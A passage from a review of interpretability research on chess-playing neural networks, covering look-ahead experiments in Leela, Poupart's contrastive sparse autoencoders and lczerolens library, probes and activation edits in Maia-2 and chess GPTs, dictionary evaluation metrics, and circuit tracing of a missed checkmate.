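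Jenner thought the network might often have found the first move in these problems without identifying why it worked. His own filtering was designed to exclude such cases. He also found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic's results are mainly evidence against reliable search that reaches an evaluation of the position. As the critic acknowledged, they are compatible with occasional look-ahead along one line.

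### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network. Counting starts with the move about to be played, so the seventh is the player's fourth. Probes detected the seventh move's target square with low accuracy, though still better than probes on a random network. Patching showed clearer effects for the fifth move, at least in some kinds of puzzle.

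Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The effect of a future move was strongest when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved elsewhere. It was weakest when the player moved to the square the opponent had just occupied. The same pattern held whether the sequence began at the first, third or fifth move, and L12H12 also seemed to carry information back from the later moves. A mechanism that works at several depths is harder to explain as a set of separately memorised tactics. But L12H12 mattered much more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, which suggests specialisation. Cruz does not claim to settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

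Cruz also came closer to testing for search. He collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that the network uses information about what follows each candidate. But when two moves share nearly all the probability, lowering one raises the other, so this effect does not require the network to compare the lines. L12H12 appeared to handle the two lines independently.

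Jenner described a related, unpublished test to Filan. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a winning sequence, disrupting one left the network's evaluation high, while disrupting both made it fall by more than the two separate effects combined. Search would produce this pattern, because it needs only one of the two lines to win. The team did not find a way to repeat the test across many puzzles.

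### Correct solutions that the network discards

The network can also find the right move through look-ahead but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann and two colleagues applied Leela's policy output to the activations after each layer, which gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle or late layer but no longer did in the final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues.

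They repeated the look-ahead experiments on this set and found similar patterns. The third move's target square was unusually important, cutting the single link in L12H12 had a large effect in over a tenth of puzzles, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy (90% for puzzles the network solved). The failure therefore seems to occur after the look-ahead. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move.

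Sandmann and colleagues attribute this forgetting to a learned preference for safety. To test the idea, they shifted the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 new puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. Shifts in random directions had much smaller effects. However, the shifted network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that the original had not solved at any layer. Puzzles reward bold moves, so part of the gain may come from bolder play in general rather than from recovering solutions the network had already found.

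The final layer improves play overall, so the safety preference is not simply a defect. In tournament games, the policy read from the next-to-last layer had a rating of 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the complete network. The training objective does not favour the mistake either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. These results support the claim that Leela looks ahead, but finding a correct line does not guarantee that the network will play it. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved, so their dataset could not show how often it finds a correct line and then rejects it.

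### Poupart's planned reproduction and his software

Poupart's December 2024 blog draft, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead*, discussed the look-ahead findings. He distinguished two directions of patching. Putting corrupted activations into a normal run, as Jenner and colleagues did, tests whether a component is necessary, while putting normal activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Poupart accepted that the network has a planning mechanism but called its details "still fuzzy", because it was unclear whether the network considers a single line or how it rules out others.

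Poupart planned to reproduce the experiments with lczerolens, his open-source Python library for analysing Leela networks, and then extend them to other models. The draft has headings for attention patterns, probing, patching and other models, but each section contains only the words "Empty for now". The library's *Tutorials* page once listed a notebook with the same title as the draft, but the menu in *Run and replay search*, from August 2026, no longer includes it.

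Cruz and Sandmann's team have each since repeated the main experiments, so the original findings no longer depend on one group, but both used the same network as Jenner and colleagues. The comparison with other models would therefore now be the most valuable part of Poupart's plan. Patching individual squares should also work on the convolutional network he used for the CSAE, and would show whether look-ahead arises there without attention heads.

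The lczerolens library could make such comparisons easier. Jenner recalled in his post that he and his colleagues spent considerable time building their own tools for Leela. With lczerolens, researchers can load Leela networks, get their predicted moves and draw heat maps on the board. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lczerolens*, version 0.3.0 added patching, puzzle datasets and better support for SAEs. The library also works with general interpretability packages, including TDHook, which Poupart (2025) developed for models with several inputs or outputs.

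There is little sign that other researchers have adopted *lczerolens*. Ecosyste.ms recorded 406 downloads in a month but no packages that depend on the library, and Poupart had submitted 62 of its 65 proposed code changes. The paper that cites it is his own on TDHook. By contrast, Sandmann and colleagues built on the code that Jenner's team released. By September 2026, lczerolens had a broader description, "lc0 interoperability and chess-decision analysis", and its newer tutorials covered replaying searches and comparing how two networks evaluate a position.

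## Testing whether the network uses what it represents

A linear probe can find a concept in a network's activations even if the network never uses it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their probes showed only correlation, and Jenner and colleagues relied more on patching than on probes.

Maia-2 can represent chess concepts accurately without using them to choose the best move. The network predicts the move that a human player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They then changed only the rating given to the network. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts were right about 96% of the time at every rating, but the network chose the best move in only 14.4% of these positions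 for ratings below 1200, compared with 89.4% for ratings of 1800 to 1999.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's output layer. On new positions, the share of best moves in the lowest band rose to 82.8%. The activations for weak players therefore contained enough information to find most of the best moves. But the new output layer learned from the correct answers, so the result doesn't show how Maia-2 normally turns those activations into a weak player's move.

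### Deleting a piece from the internal board

Leela receives the location of every piece as input, so finding those locations in its activations is unsurprising. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies networks that have to infer the board from the moves. Karvonen trained two small GPTs, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, on the written moves of 16 million human games. The networks read text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time and learned to predict the next character. They never received a board or the rules, but the larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

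Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square, with 13 possible answers: empty, or one of six piece types for either side. The best probes were right for 99.6% of squares, against 74.7% for probes on a network with random weights. Guessing does fairly well here because many squares are empty. Another probe judged whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the random network.

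To find out whether the network uses its internal board, Karvonen edited it:

1. Find a piece that the network is about to move, such as a white pawn on c2.
2. Take the direction that the c2 probe uses to detect "my pawn", and subtract a multiple of it from the activations in several layers.
3. Leave the text of the game as it was.
4. Draw five moves from the network and check whether they would be legal if the pawn were gone.

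He repeated this for 5,000 positions. The larger network gave these results:

| | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Intervention | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the intervention, most moves are illegal on the altered board because the network picks moves for the missing piece. The rise to 92.0% might only mean that the edit discourages moves by that piece. The fall on the real board is better evidence that the network treats the square as empty, since it sometimes moves another piece there. The two percentages in the bottom row imply that at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only on the altered board.

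One edit that deleted the c2 pawn also made the other pawns fainter in a heat map of the internal board. In the smaller, eight-layer network, editing the best single layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing only the last layer made 42.5% legal, barely more than the 41.0% without any edit.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the test on their own 12-layer GPT and measured how much probability it gave to legal moves. After edits based on linear probes, the network gave an average of 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal on the altered board. Adding random vectors of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size.

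### A vector for playing strength

Karvonen also tested whether the network uses its estimate of the players' skill. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones, then subtracted:

v = mean(h in strong games) − mean(h in weak games)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations should make the network play as if the players were strong, and subtracting it should make the network play as if they were weak. In each condition, the network played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

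| Larger network | No intervention | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The gain is largest after a random opening. Karvonen suggests that the network infers from the strange position that the players are weak, and so predicts weak moves. His skill probe supports this, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The vector seems to restore ability that the network already had, much as the new output layer did for Maia-2.

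Karvonen calls this technique "contrastive activations", but it has little in common with Poupart's contrastive training. Karvonen subtracts one average activation from another to get a single direction, which requires no dictionary and no training. He also added this direction to the network's activations and counted the wins. Poupart's preprint has no corresponding step for the d-features.

### Interventions can mislead too

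Random vectors are a weak control if almost any chess-related direction would affect the output. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) describes such a case in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search. The concept was the absolute pin, in which a piece may not move because it shields its own king. A linear probe detected pins much better than several baselines did, and shifting activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluations.

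Two further checks weakened the result. A "placebo" direction, for the broader idea of a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect at the same strength, although it was nearly at right angles to the direction being tested. The network's recommended move rarely changed. The probe also worked best at a different layer from the intervention. An intervention can thus show that a direction affects the output without showing that the network uses the concept the direction is labelled with, or that the concept decides the move.

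Karvonen's deletion test is less open to this objection because removing a particular pawn should make specific moves legal or illegal, which anyone can check against the rules of chess. Concepts such as "king safety" or "a good plan" cannot be checked this way.

### Removing CSAE features one at a time

The reviewers of Poupart's workshop paper also complained that he did not show how his features affect decisions in actual chess. The preprint contains no test of this, but Poupart reported one on his workshop poster, comparing the CSAE with an ordinary SAE on Lichess puzzles.

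He first recorded the network's perplexity on the puzzles, a measure of how badly it predicts the moves:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the network gives to the right move, presumably the puzzle's solution. If it always gives that move 50%, the perplexity is 2, and at 25% it is 4. Poupart then replaced the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded R². Finally, he removed each feature in turn and measured perplexity and R² again.

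The poster shows the results as a density plot of features' effects on reconstruction (horizontal axis) and perplexity (vertical axis). According to the caption, CSAE features had more "planning impact" and SAE features had more impact on reconstruction. This is the best evidence in Poupart's work that the contrastive loss has a useful effect. An ordinary SAE is likely to devote features to whatever makes up most of the activations, whether or not it matters for the next move. The result suggests that the CSAE's dictionary is more focused on what does matter for that move.

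The poster does not give an average effect for either method, a margin of error, or the number of puzzles or features tested. It also does not separate the effects of c-features and d-features. If the c-features caused most of the effect, the comparison would provide little evidence about Poupart's idea that d-features hold the planning concepts. The CSAE needs two positions as input, but the poster does not explain which two Poupart took from each puzzle.

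Reconstruction quality could also distort the comparison. If the CSAE's reconstruction was poorer, the network may already have been close to failing, so that removing a feature did more damage. Reporting the perplexity after reconstruction but before removing any features would have helped rule this out.

The term "planning impact" also overstates what a change in perplexity measures. Removing a feature that marks the enemy queen would make almost any puzzle harder, even though that feature involves no plan. To connect a feature with planning, Poupart would have needed an experiment closer to Jenner's, in which the important square was the target of a future move.

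Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) later described the general problem in similar terms in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They recommend SAEs and activation patching, among other tools, for studying systems of several learning agents. But they warn of "interpretability illusions" and of metrics with "limited predictive power", and they list separating causal effects as an open challenge. They want standard evaluations, including tests on unfamiliar data, because researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with.

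### Scoring a dictionary against the board

Some of those correct answers come from board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two GPTs, one that plays chess and one that plays Othello. They scored the features against properties that code can check, such as "there is a knight on f3".

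Their first measure, coverage, finds the feature that best detects each property and averages the scores:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(feature, g)

*G* is the list of properties, *g* is one of them, and the maximum is over all features in the dictionary. Coverage is 1 if every property has a feature that detects it perfectly. For the second measure, board reconstruction, the researchers first find features that are at least 95% precise for some property in 1,000 games. Then, in a separate set of 1,000 games, they mark a property as present whenever one of its features is active, and score the resulting board against the real one.

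| Chess, piece locations | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs picked up some of what the network had learned, but they missed information that linear probes could read. A feature for a common arrangement of pieces is precise for each piece in it, but inactive when those pieces are arranged differently. Several such features together can recover most of the board, so reconstruction can be much higher than coverage. Dictionaries of 8,192 features also did better than those of 4,096 on the new measures, a difference that did not appear on the usual ones.

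One of their features detected a rook's threat to a queen anywhere on the board, with precision above 95%. Tactical properties like this would be better for testing a CSAE than piece locations, which Leela's input already contains.

Karvonen and colleagues concede that the scores depend on which properties researchers think to include, and do not directly address what people can do with the features. A third measure in the study comes closer to the question of use. They replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and calculated

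loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where *H* is the network's normal prediction error, *H\** its error with the reconstruction and *H₀* its error with the activations set to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm. Poupart's R² cannot show this, because whatever the CSAE failed to reconstruct might be irrelevant to the next move or essential to it. But loss recovered judges the dictionary as a whole, and a good score would not show what any single feature does.

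Davis and colleagues had almost no success using SAEs to delete pieces. They tried edits based on a probe trained on the SAE's features and edits based on the difference between average feature values with and without the piece. With both methods, the share of probability on legal moves stayed at about 41%, almost the same as with no edit. They attribute this to the SAE learning whatever features make activations easy to reconstruct, which need not match chess concepts. The SAE-based probes were also much worse at reading the board than ordinary probes, so the edits may have failed partly because they used the wrong direction.

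SAE features do influence moves in other settings. Jiao and colleagues amplified features associated with relevant concepts in Maia-2, and the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The accuracy of the concept probes hardly changed, so the intervention seems to have altered how much the concepts influenced the moves rather than whether the network represented them.

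### Tracing a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Rui Lin and colleagues extended this approach from one layer to all of BT4, a Leela transformer. Besides attention layers, a transformer has MLP layers, which process each square separately. An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. Lin and colleagues wanted features that describe the computation between such points, so they trained sparse replacements for the attention and MLP layers.

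For the MLP layers they used transcoders, which predict a layer's output *y* from its input *x*:

z = TopK(Wx + b),  ŷ = Dz + d

*W*, *b*, *D* and *d* are learned, and TopK keeps the 30 largest of 16,384 feature values on each square and sets the rest to zero. For attention, they used Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Each Lorsa feature carries a single number to a square and shows which other squares it came from. The substitutes are approximate, accounting for more than 60% of the variation in each layer's output. Attention in the middle layers was the hardest to copy.

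Lin and colleagues wrote rules for selected features and checked them with code. Precision and recall here measure how well each feature detects the cases that fit its rule.

| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
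| A square where an enemy rook or queen may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

Simple features match their rules almost perfectly, while tactical ones match less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to features being narrower than the rules, with several features sharing one concept. This is plausible, but a wrong label would also produce low recall. Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, also scored the consistency of features' activations from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

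To test use, Lin and colleagues changed a feature's contribution and measured the effect on the probability of a move:

h̃ = h + α(a·w)

Here *a* is the feature's value and *w* is its direction in the activations. Setting α = −1 removes the feature, and setting α = −2 reverses its contribution. The researchers kept the features with the largest effects and linked those that affected one another, producing a map of how the network gets from a position to a move.

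Their main example is a position in which White can checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 finds 99.6% of mates in one, but here it gave the highest probability, 35.8%, to a pawn capture instead.

| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three Lorsa features from carrying information from the bishop to h7 | 23.4% |
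| Copy a "defended by a rook" feature onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board itself | 91.7% |

The interventions on the bishop and the rook make sense in chess terms, because the queen needs the bishop's support and a rook defending h7 would spoil the mate. Removing the contribution of the bishop features had only a small effect. The effect became dramatic (0.7%) only when the researchers reversed that contribution, which puts the network in a state it may never reach on its own.

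The g2 pawn plays no part in the mate, so its effect is more surprising. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes White's queen and king look secure, and that the network therefore plays too cautiously. Removing the feature had nearly the same effect as removing the pawn, which is strong evidence that the network uses this feature to register the pawn. The evidence for the rest of the explanation is weaker. When they reversed the queen-exchange feature, which they take to signal a protected queen, the mating move gained only 3.62 of the roughly 62 percentage points to be explained.

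They also traced a mate in two that starts with a knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook on h4. Before the sacrifice, features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and information from them reached g6. This supports Jenner and colleagues' finding of look-ahead.

Lin and colleagues call the earlier chess studies, including Poupart's, "primarily static and local". This is a fair description of Poupart's work. It is local because each CSAE describes activations at a single layer, and static in the sense that he did not trace how one feature leads to another, although he did compare positions at different points in a line.

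One of their findings bears on Poupart's choice of pairs. For each position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7% of all the features on the two lists appeared on both, and under 2% did when the network strongly preferred one move. Much of the contrast between a better and a worse move may therefore already exist in the position before either move, which Poupart's training assigns to the c-features.
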